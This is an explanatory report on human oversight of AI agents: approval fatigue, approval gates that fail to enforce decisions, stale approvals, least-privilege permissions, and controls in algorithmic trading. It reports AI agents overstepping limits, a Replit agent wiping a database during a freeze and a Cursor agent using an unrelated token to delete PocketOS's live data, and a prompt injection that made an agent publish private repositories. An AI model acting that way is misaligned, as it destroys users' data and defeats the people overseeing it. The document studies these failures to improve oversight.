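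However, the plot can look right even when the labels are wrong. The programming languages Python and MATLAB number items differently, with Python counting from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs and the lines still alternate, but each label describes the wrong moment. Reviewers need another check to catch this, such as comparing a few labels with the video.

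Both checks depend on someone who knows the subject well enough to predict what a sound analysis should look like. A team can write some of that knowledge into the agent's instructions, which also gives the reviewer a standard to check against. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be, and the project's supervisor worried that too much detail would "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. That matters less in ordinary work, where the agent is allowed help, but writing out every step takes time and can cancel the benefit of delegating.

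### Lapsing attention or a change of strategy

A reviewer who sees one good result after another has less and less reason to look closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Automation bias is a broader tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for evidence against it.

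In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found signs of automation bias among 17 developers they interviewed. Some assumed that the agent had followed its plan, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. Many skimmed what they were reviewing. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know well, where they were least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had released a feature in Go, despite not having known the programming language a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

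The largest body of data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to March 2026 figures, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most proposed actions are harmless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they were not approving everything by reflex.

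Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

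Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, especially in programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. But interruptions could also rise because experienced users take on harder tasks that need more input, and not every interruption catches an error. About 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study rarely watched their agents at work, although they mostly delegated small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked for the same company.

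Other evidence suggests that attention does lapse. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 28% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

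Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust does, since a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents would still inspect the code just as closely. The argument is weak, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved.

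More direct evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. The testers also had none of their own work at stake. Anthropic published the result to support its decision to stop asking for manual approval by default.

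Reviewers' attention can recover after a visible failure, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

Researchers could test the two readings by planting harmless errors of similar difficulty in the everyday work of new and experienced users, following the users for months and recording the share of errors they stop in time. If attention lapses, that share should fall with experience. If people have moved to watching for trouble, it should hold steady or rise even as they approve fewer steps, and their interruptions should cluster around the bad actions. Records of approvals and interruptions can't distinguish the two readings because they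 leave out every error that nobody noticed.

### How many reviewers it would take

Even attentive reviewers have only so many hours. Take an invented company whose agents carry out 1,000 actions a day that are worth reviewing. Assume that 2% of them are wrong, which makes 20 errors, and that one person can review for six hours a day. The calculation needs two formulas:

- reviewer hours = actions reviewed × seconds per review ÷ 3,600
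- errors that pass = all errors − (errors among the reviewed actions × detection rate)

Every input in the table below is an assumption. The 14% detection rate comes from Anthropic's paid testers, and the 80% is only a target. The 40% rate and the eight minutes are close to the averages in the Python experiment, where the time included getting the code written and repaired.

| Way of reviewing | Actions reviewed | Seconds each | Reviewer hours a day | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
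|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance at everything | 1,000 | 10 | 2.8 | 14% | 3 | 17 |
| Examine everything | 1,000 | 480 | 133 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Examine the riskiest tenth, containing half the errors | 100 | 480 | 13 | 40% | 4 | 16 |
| The same, with better evidence for the reviewer | 100 | 480 | 13 | 80% | 8 | 12 |

It would take 23 people to examine everything, and they would still miss more than half the errors. One person could glance at everything in half a day, but would pass the fiftieth prompt in under ten minutes. If their detection rate then fell to 5%, as it did among the testers, they would catch about one error a day.

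The last row shows the same result as examining everything, in a tenth of the hours. This would require evidence as revealing as Ryo's plot of the fly's legs, and a reliable way to pick out the risky actions. If the actions were picked no better than by chance, the reviewers would see two of the 20 errors instead of ten.

A system's accuracy isn't a good guide to how much reviewing it needs either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That gap would add about 13 hours of reviewing a day at the invented company, where each review takes eight minutes.

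Some organisations now give part of the reviewing to a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. The one Anthropic described in March 2026 missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

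## Making approvals and permissions control the agent's actions

Many agent systems have an approval gate, a checkpoint where the system waits for a person to accept or reject a proposed action. Clicking "Reject" stops a bad action only if the underlying software, which the reviewer never sees, enforces the decision. The screen can show "rejected" even though the action went ahead, or "approved" even though it was never carried out.

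Before agents, people often approved an action and carried it out in a single step. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who approves a change to shared code on GitHub, a site where teams store and review software. The programmer was typically logged in with the credential that authorised the change. Now the agent's software may hold that credential while the person reads the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without the person's approval.

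### From a click to an effect

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to cancel two orders, and the shop requires a person to approve each cancellation. The agent's model first produces a tool call, a structured instruction to cancel a particular order. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a gate that then saves the complete call, sends a request to the approver and pauses work on that cancellation. If the person approves, the software loads the saved call and resumes from the same point, so the details cannot change during the wait. If the person rejects the call, the agent receives the refusal and the reason.

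*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into three links. The model chooses the call. The harness, the software that runs the model and its tools, schedules, pauses and resumes the call. The workflow then sends the person's decision to whatever makes the change, such as the shop's order system.

Any of these links can break. The model may cancel one order and then ask again about the other, even though the person approved both. The harness may store the approval but never restart the paused step. The workflow may send both answers down the same branch, so that "Reject" also cancels the order. In each case the approval log is accurate, because it records only what the person decided.

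### Two obligations

Deng and colleagues measure separately whether rejected work stops and whether approved work finishes. They call the first obligation refusal safety: once a person has rejected an effect, it must not occur, even if the system later reverses it. The other is bounded authorization completeness. Every approved action must finish within a set limit, such as a number of conversation turns, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold. In plain words, their formulas are:

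- unfinished work = actions authorised by the latest decision − actions confirmed as done
- completeness = yes if every authorised action that is still possible and valid is done within the limit; otherwise no

If a person approves cancelling order A and rejects cancelling order B, the system has to cancel A and leave B alone. Cancelling neither order would satisfy refusal safety but not completeness.

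The share of rejected actions an agent prevents means little without the share of approved actions it completes, and vice versa. In tests by Deng and colleagues, a baseline that never acted prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A baseline that always acted completed every approved action but also carried out every rejected one. Leaving approved work unfinished can also be dangerous. In a hypothetical example from Deng and colleagues, an officer approves the cancellation of two military strikes, but the agent cancels only one and asks again about the other, which is still active.

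### How often each link broke

Deng and colleagues found that three models nearly always followed an approval or rejection. They gave each model 100 retail cases and ran every case once with an approval and once with a rejection. To score the results, they checked the shop's records instead of asking another language model to judge. The models completed 293 of the 300 approved actions (96 for GPT-6.1-Sol, 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and all 100 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and none of the 300 rejected ones.

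Leaving some of the seven approvals unfinished may have been good judgement. In one, GPT-6.1-Sol disclosed that an exchange involved a price difference and asked for confirmation. Others were plain mistakes, such as confusing the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In a larger set of 3,300 approvals, the models left 68 (about 2%) unfinished.

To test the harness, the researchers kept the model's calls and the person's decisions fixed. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approvals and the business records, but when the pause came at certain points where the process branched or its branches rejoined, it did not put the approved step back on its list of work. With the scheduling repaired, CrewAI carried out all 672 actions. The researchers ran 42 proposals repeatedly through situations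 chosen to expose faults, so the 50% failure rate does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, the software carried out only one of them, in all three tasks and with all three models. It carried out both when the person approved them in separate replies. A reviewer with a long queue might well combine approvals in this way.

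Some workflows go ahead with an action even after a person rejects it. Deng and colleagues tested public workflows for n8n, a tool that links applications into automated processes, and intercepted the outside services so that the tests had no real effects. They could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59 workflows. After "Reject", 55 stopped the action and four went ahead. Three never checked the answer. One of these sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field, and changing the word to "Pending" fixed the problem.

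All four workflows had an approval step, so an inspector who checked only whether one existed would have passed them. Four of 59 is about 7%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 16%. The sample also came from publicly shared workflows, which may differ from those that companies run.

### When an approval goes stale

A correct approval can become wrong before the action runs. Deng and colleagues tested this with banking tools in Agno, another agent framework. A person approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment went out before the transfer ran.

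In an invented example, the account might hold £10,000 and need a reserve of £4,000. When the person approves a £5,000 transfer, it is acceptable because £5,000 would remain. If a £2,000 payment settles before the transfer is made, the transfer would leave only £3,000 and should not go ahead. In the tests, Agno made the transfer in all four such cases with each of the three models.

In another test, the person typed a new instruction that withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one. Agno made the old transfer before it processed the new instruction, because the harness still held the earlier approval and a message in the conversation did not cancel it.

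*Agent-First Tool API* recommends saving the call, which prevents the request from changing while it waits for approval, but the account can still change during that time. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes that, after approval, the software should evaluate the action again using the current state before letting it run.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the current state and can use it only once. If a company approves an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the approval is no longer valid. The system also compares what the action changes with what the person approved. For example, marking an invoice as paid might trigger a database rule that creates a notification nobody approved. The system holds both changes in a reversible state, finds the mismatch and undoes them.

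In tests on 206 business tasks, this system let every correct change through and blocked every incorrect one the researchers tried. But it can undo only changes that the database can hold back. Once a payment has gone to an outside bank, the system can stop later steps from relying on it but cannot recall the money.

Rechecking also creates work. If every movement in a busy account cancels an approval, people will face the same request repeatedly, which is likely to cause approval fatigue. If too few changes cancel it, the agent will act on stale approvals. Someone therefore has to write down the conditions that matter, such as the reserve, in a form the software can check. The software will miss any condition the approver assumed but never stated.

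Bindschaedler and colleagues would put these checks in a separate piece of software that holds the credential, so that the agent cannot act alone. Before acting, this software confirms that the workflow passed through the required approval, that the decision was made under the rules in force when the transaction began, and that the item is identical to the one approved. If the system is reusing an earlier decision or applying an automatic rule, the software also checks that this is allowed. They have tested the design on synthetic workflows and past records, but not in a live approval system.

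The design fails if the agent can get the credential some other way. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can typically access the user's credentials when they run commands.

### Permissions for actions nobody reviews

An approval gate only covers actions that reach it. The agent's permissions determine what else it can do. The usual principle is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires.

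*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that must summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, a project's store of code. The task needs two read-only tools. If the user connects the assistant with a common type of broad token, which works like a password for software, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. The paper cites a reported attack that exploited this kind of access. A malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that only allowed reading the one repository would have prevented this.

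But the user's next task might be to fix the code, which a read-only token would block. Narrow permissions lead to more requests, and users who want to get on with their work are likely to grant broad permissions. Agents don't reliably choose the safer option either. In a study that Parkinson and colleagues cite, six of 11 agents picked a tool with more privileges than they needed in over 30% of cases.

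One proposal is to give an agent a small set of permanent permissions and lend it more for short periods. Each loan would use up part of a budget, and the software would refuse dangerous combinations, such as simultaneous access to private data, untrusted content and an outside channel. The idea is reasonable, but nobody yet knows how well it works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's lasting identity.

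An agent that has been told not to do something may still be able to do it. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the software company Replit wiped a user's database during a "code and action freeze", despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, therefore want software outside the agent to enforce its limits. That can mean narrow credentials, separate test and live systems, delays on irreversible actions, and backups that the agent cannot reach.

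### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

1. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.
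2. A credential did not match. The agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete data.
4. The agent sent one deletion command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.
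5. The volume held live data and its backups. The newest backup that PocketOS could then recover was three months old.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, adds that the volume had the same name in the test and live systems. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That may be true, but a model's own explanation is weak evidence of why it acted.

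Crane wrote that every Railway token had full access. Railway's explanation, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the company did offer narrower tokens but had not made the choice obvious. It also says that a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Automated scripts had long relied on the API to act immediately.

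This gap had already come up in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee explained there that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made on the website.

PocketOS got its data back. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday, two days after the deletion. Railway had kept separate disaster backups off-site, and its chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane.

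The table compares the measures that might have helped. The last column is a judgement based on these accounts.

| Measure | Was it in place? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions against destructive actions | Yes | None: the agent could still send the command |
| Token limited to domain changes | No | Would have blocked the deletion |
| Token limited to the test system | No, though Railway offered tokens for a single environment | Would have protected live data, but could not have managed live domains |
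| Confirmation that the agent could not give itself | No | Would have helped if the person recognised the volume as live |
| 48-hour delay on deletion | Only on the website | Would have let PocketOS undo the deletion quickly |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Yes, at Railway | Saved the data but did not prevent two days of disruption |

The best prevention would have been a token that could only change domains. Restricting it to one environment might not have been enough, because a token for managing domains on the live system could still have had permission to delete live data. Crane therefore asked for tokens that customers can restrict by operation as well as by environment and resource.

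The delay would have left the most room for human error, since it works even if everyone has overlooked a powerful token. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now have the same 48-hour window. A delay still depends on someone noticing the deletion in time, which was easy at PocketOS because its systems went down at once. It is less useful when nobody notices for a month, and a company cannot take back private data once an agent has published it.

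### Testing a gate with one case and two answers

A deployer can check an approval gate as Deng and colleagues did, by running the same case twice, once with "Approve" and once with "Reject", and looking at the system's final state after each run.

In the invented repeat-prescription example, a pharmacist must now approve any change of dose. The patient's record lists 5 mg, but the hospital has written to request 10 mg. The practice makes a test copy of the record and captures outgoing prescriptions so that none reaches a real pharmacy. It also saves the agent's proposal to change the dose and issue the tablets, so that both runs start from the same point.

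Before running anything, the practice writes down what it should find:

| What to check | After "Approve" | After "Reject" |
|---|---|---|
| Dose in the record | 10 mg | 5 mg |
| Outgoing prescriptions | One, for 10 mg | None |
| Other changes | Only the record of the decision | Only the record of the decision |

A tester runs the case with "Approve", waits for the agreed time limit, and reads the database and the captured prescriptions directly. The tester then restores the starting copy and repeats the run with "Reject". Neither the agent's closing message nor a green tick on the screen counts as evidence.

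If the workflow issues the prescription after both "Approve" and "Reject", the decision isn't controlling the action. If it issues the prescription in neither case, the approved work has been lost, and the test hasn't shown that "Reject" blocks anything, because the system may be unable to issue prescriptions at all. The test should also check for other changes, since a system could leave the dose alone after a rejection but still tell the patient that it had changed.

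The practice can then vary the case to look for the faults described above. It can restart the software while the request is waiting, answer two requests together, or approve the dose change but reject the prescription. It can also approve the change and then add a new kidney result that makes the higher dose unsafe. The prescription should not go out until someone has looked at the result.

One pair of runs is enough to find a workflow that always ignores "Reject", but catching a model that ignores it only occasionally takes more. If a rejected action never happens in *n* independent runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84). Ten clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, and 100 with a rate as high as 3.7%. Bringing the upper end below 1% takes about 380 clean runs, and even then the result applies only to cases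 like those tested.

The PocketOS agent could have passed all of these tests, because its deletion never went through an approval gate, so permissions need a separate test. A deployer can collect every credential the agent could find on its machine, including those in unrelated files, and try to delete a disposable test volume with each one. If a deletion succeeds, the agent could do the same.

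## Limits and emergency stops in algorithmic trading

An approval gate works only if a person has time to answer. In electronic trading there usually isn't time, so brokers and exchanges rely on hard limits, which software enforces no matter what orders a trader or trading program submits. They also need ways to stop everything quickly. Regulators have required such controls for more than 15 years, and their reports on three expensive failures describe which controls were missing or badly set.

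### How the floor broker disappeared

A share order used to go through several people. A customer telephoned a broker, who wrote out a ticket, and a floor broker took it to the trading floor to find someone to trade with. Either broker could ask whether the customer meant to sell 100,000 shares rather than 10,000. In the US, computers that match buy and sell orders have mostly replaced dealing face to face or by telephone, as Mahoney and Rauterberg describe in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*.

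A trader now typically gives a large order to an algorithm, which splits it into many small ones and sends them to exchanges. High-frequency traders, the fastest firms, complete trades in microseconds or milliseconds and account for roughly 55% of US trading volume, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016). A person can still check the large order before the algorithm starts, but nobody can read the small ones before they are executed.

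In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, explain that manual checks may be enough for an order that a floor broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system helps to carry out the trade, the broker must run automated checks first.

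### The Flash Crash: selling without regard to price

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated jointly. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-Mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

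Trading volume is a poor guide to how many people want to buy. For example, an algorithm that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume reached 40,000, it would sell 3,600, although no new buyer had arrived. Something similar happened shortly after 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

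The company had sold on this scale once in the previous year, using manual trading along with algorithms that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price fell, but the algorithm used on 6 May had no setting for this.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to rise. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, and it must have sold more contracts in those last six minutes (about 40,000) than in the 13 minutes before the pause (about 35,000). Because the price rose despite this selling, the algorithm can't be the whole explanation for the earlier fall, and the number of buyers willing to trade also mattered.

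In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual trading accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price ahead of slower traders. The regulators based part of their account of the crash on an early version of this paper, so neither independently confirms the other.

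A separate crisis then hit individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had set their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check what was happening. Pausing made sense for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that there were no real buyers for some sell orders, and some shares traded for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The afternoon's trading was hard to reconstruct, which helped persuade regulators to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared record of orders across US markets.

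### Knight Capital: a limit connected to nothing

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's router, the software that sent orders to exchanges, took in large "parent" orders and sent out smaller "child" orders until the parent orders were filled. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and no second person checked the work. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that tracked when a Power Peg order was complete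 and did not retest Power Peg.

When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, Power Peg switched on and kept sending child orders with no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each trade would have needed more than 11,000 hours.

Knight had received a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

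The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which could have contained the damage if anyone had connected it to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

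### The Nordic flash crash: a warning the trader could override

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order passed through the firm's systems.

1. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.
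2. The trader checked the size in one field on the screen. A data feed was down, so the software multiplied the number of units by a default price of −1. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected.
3. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings".
4. Blocks that the trader could not override removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A last box gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".
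5. The trading system refused seven more orders and began to sell the rest in slices that it had scheduled across the day. Its controls suspended 242 orders after they had begun to trade.
6. About 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader looked at a separate screen that showed the desk's overall risk, saw that it was wrong, and found the mistake. Cancelling took several attempts and about three more minutes.

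By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. The event became known as the Nordic flash crash, although the orders reached exchanges in 13 countries. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades.

*Final Notice* (2024), from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, counts 65 hard blocks among the 711 warnings. The others were soft blocks, which a trader can override. One soft block applied to the value of the whole basket of shares and should have made the mistake obvious, but because of the missing data it displayed only a message that the value could not be found.

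Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the value of a whole basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but London had none. The FCA concludes that such a block would have prevented the incident, which is convincing because the order was more than 100 times that size. The scheduling did much to limit the damage, because an algorithm that sold as fast as it could would have had 14 minutes to work through orders worth $189 billion, less whatever the controls suspended.

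### The controls an order meets

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, contains the EU's main rules for firms that use trading algorithms. A firm must test its algorithms away from live trading before they handle real orders, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise each release. Every year the firm must also check that its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months.

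The new code worked on the seven servers that had it, so testing it would not have prevented Knight's losses. The SEC says that a second person checking the installation could have averted them. Citigroup tested its systems only one at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority wanted it to follow a trade through all of them, which could have exposed gaps between one system's controls and the next.

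The broker's software checks each order against preset pre-trade limits and rejects any order that falls outside them. A price limit stops an order too far from the current market price, and a size limit stops one that is too large. An exposure limit caps the total that a customer or the firm can have at risk, so it can stop a series of orders that each look normal. The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* also lists throttles, which cap how many messages a system can send in a given time.

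These limits need regular review. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold to 15%, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders that day. The firm also had a hard block on single orders above $2 billion, which it cut to $250 million three days after the incident.

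Once orders are trading, RTS 6 calls for real-time alerts when trading looks disorderly or breaches a limit. At Citigroup, the team that normally watched these trades was on leave and had handed the job to another desk. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders and passed on none of them. While prices fell, its staff were phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders. That team raised the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

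A kill switch stops an automated system at once and cancels its pending actions. Under RTS 6, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order, so that it can cancel selected orders without stopping everything. Compliance staff must always be able to use the switch or reach someone who can. But a kill switch cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had disconnected its router after ten minutes, it would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

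Exchanges have their own controls in case a firm's controls fail. After the Flash Crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. They later added price bands, which block trades outside a set range and let trades within it continue. EU rules, reproduced by Better Regulation, require exchanges to cap the number of orders each member can send per second. An exchange must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its waiting orders.

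A price-triggered halt can fail to stop a faulty system whose trades are spread over many stocks. The SEC identified 37 stocks in which Knight made up more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%. In most of the other 117 stocks Knight's faulty system traded, a 10% trigger would probably not have halted trading.

### One order, two mistakes

Suppose a customer wants to sell 20,000 shares at the current price of $10, an order worth $200,000. The table shows how the controls handle two invented mistakes. In one, a trader types two extra zeros. In the other, the order is correct but a faulty router keeps sending copies of it, much as Knight's did.

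| Control | Invented setting | Two extra zeros: 2,000,000 shares | Correct order, sent repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Check that sending stops once an order is filled | Finds nothing, because the software works | Should find the fault |
| Price limit | No sale more than 5% below the market | Passes | Passes |
| Size limit | $500,000 per order | Blocks the order, worth $20 million | Passes every copy |
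| Exposure limit | $2 million in sales and waiting orders | Would also block it | Blocks the 11th copy |
| Live monitoring | Alert if more shares go out than came in | No alert: the numbers match | Alert at the second copy |
| Kill switch | Cancels all waiting orders | Nothing to cancel | Cancels copies that have not traded |
| Exchange halt | Pause after a 10% move in five minutes | Not needed | Unlikely to trigger on $2 million of sales |

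The exposure limit works because it counts waiting orders as well as completed sales. If the router sends 100 copies a second, the limit stops it after a tenth of a second. If the limit counted only completed sales, and news of each sale took one second to arrive, the router could send about 100 copies worth $20 million before it was stopped. Knight's position limits also left out waiting orders. If the limit only raised an alert, and someone took 30 seconds to respond, the router could send 3,000 copies worth $600 million.

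Even with the limit working, the broker could sell 200,000 shares for a customer who wanted to sell 20,000, and would then have to buy back 180,000. If the price had risen by ten cents in the meantime, that would cost $18,000. The limit doesn't prevent the error, but it keeps the worst-case loss to an amount a broker can tolerate.

A tighter limit would further reduce the worst possible loss, but it would also block more genuine orders. Someone has to be able to raise the limit for a customer who really wants to sell $20 million of shares, and that should not be the person placing the order.

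### Who sets the limits and who checks them

The SEC adopted its market access rule, 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls "reasonably designed to systematically limit" their financial exposure. The controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. They must also check that each order complies with other regulations before it goes out.

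The rule contains no dollar figures, so a broker chooses its own thresholds and, according to SEC staff, should be able to show why it chose them and how they limit its exposure. The broker must generally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen them. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The rule does not cover futures, so it would not have applied to the E-Mini sales that started the Flash Crash.

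Knight was already subject to the rule in August 2012. Its compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. The review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the router case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

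RTS 6 also lets the firm decide how strict its limits are. Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up, and the number of exchanges it uses. Each year the firm must assess its compliance with the regulation and fix any deficiencies it finds. Its compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and its risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the people who run them.

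The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server so orders that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

Most of the weaknesses were in the people and paperwork around the controls. Sometimes nobody had clearly defined who owned a control. Some compliance staff poorly understood how the controls worked, which limited their ability to challenge anyone. Some firms' simulations covered too narrow a range of market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's testing.

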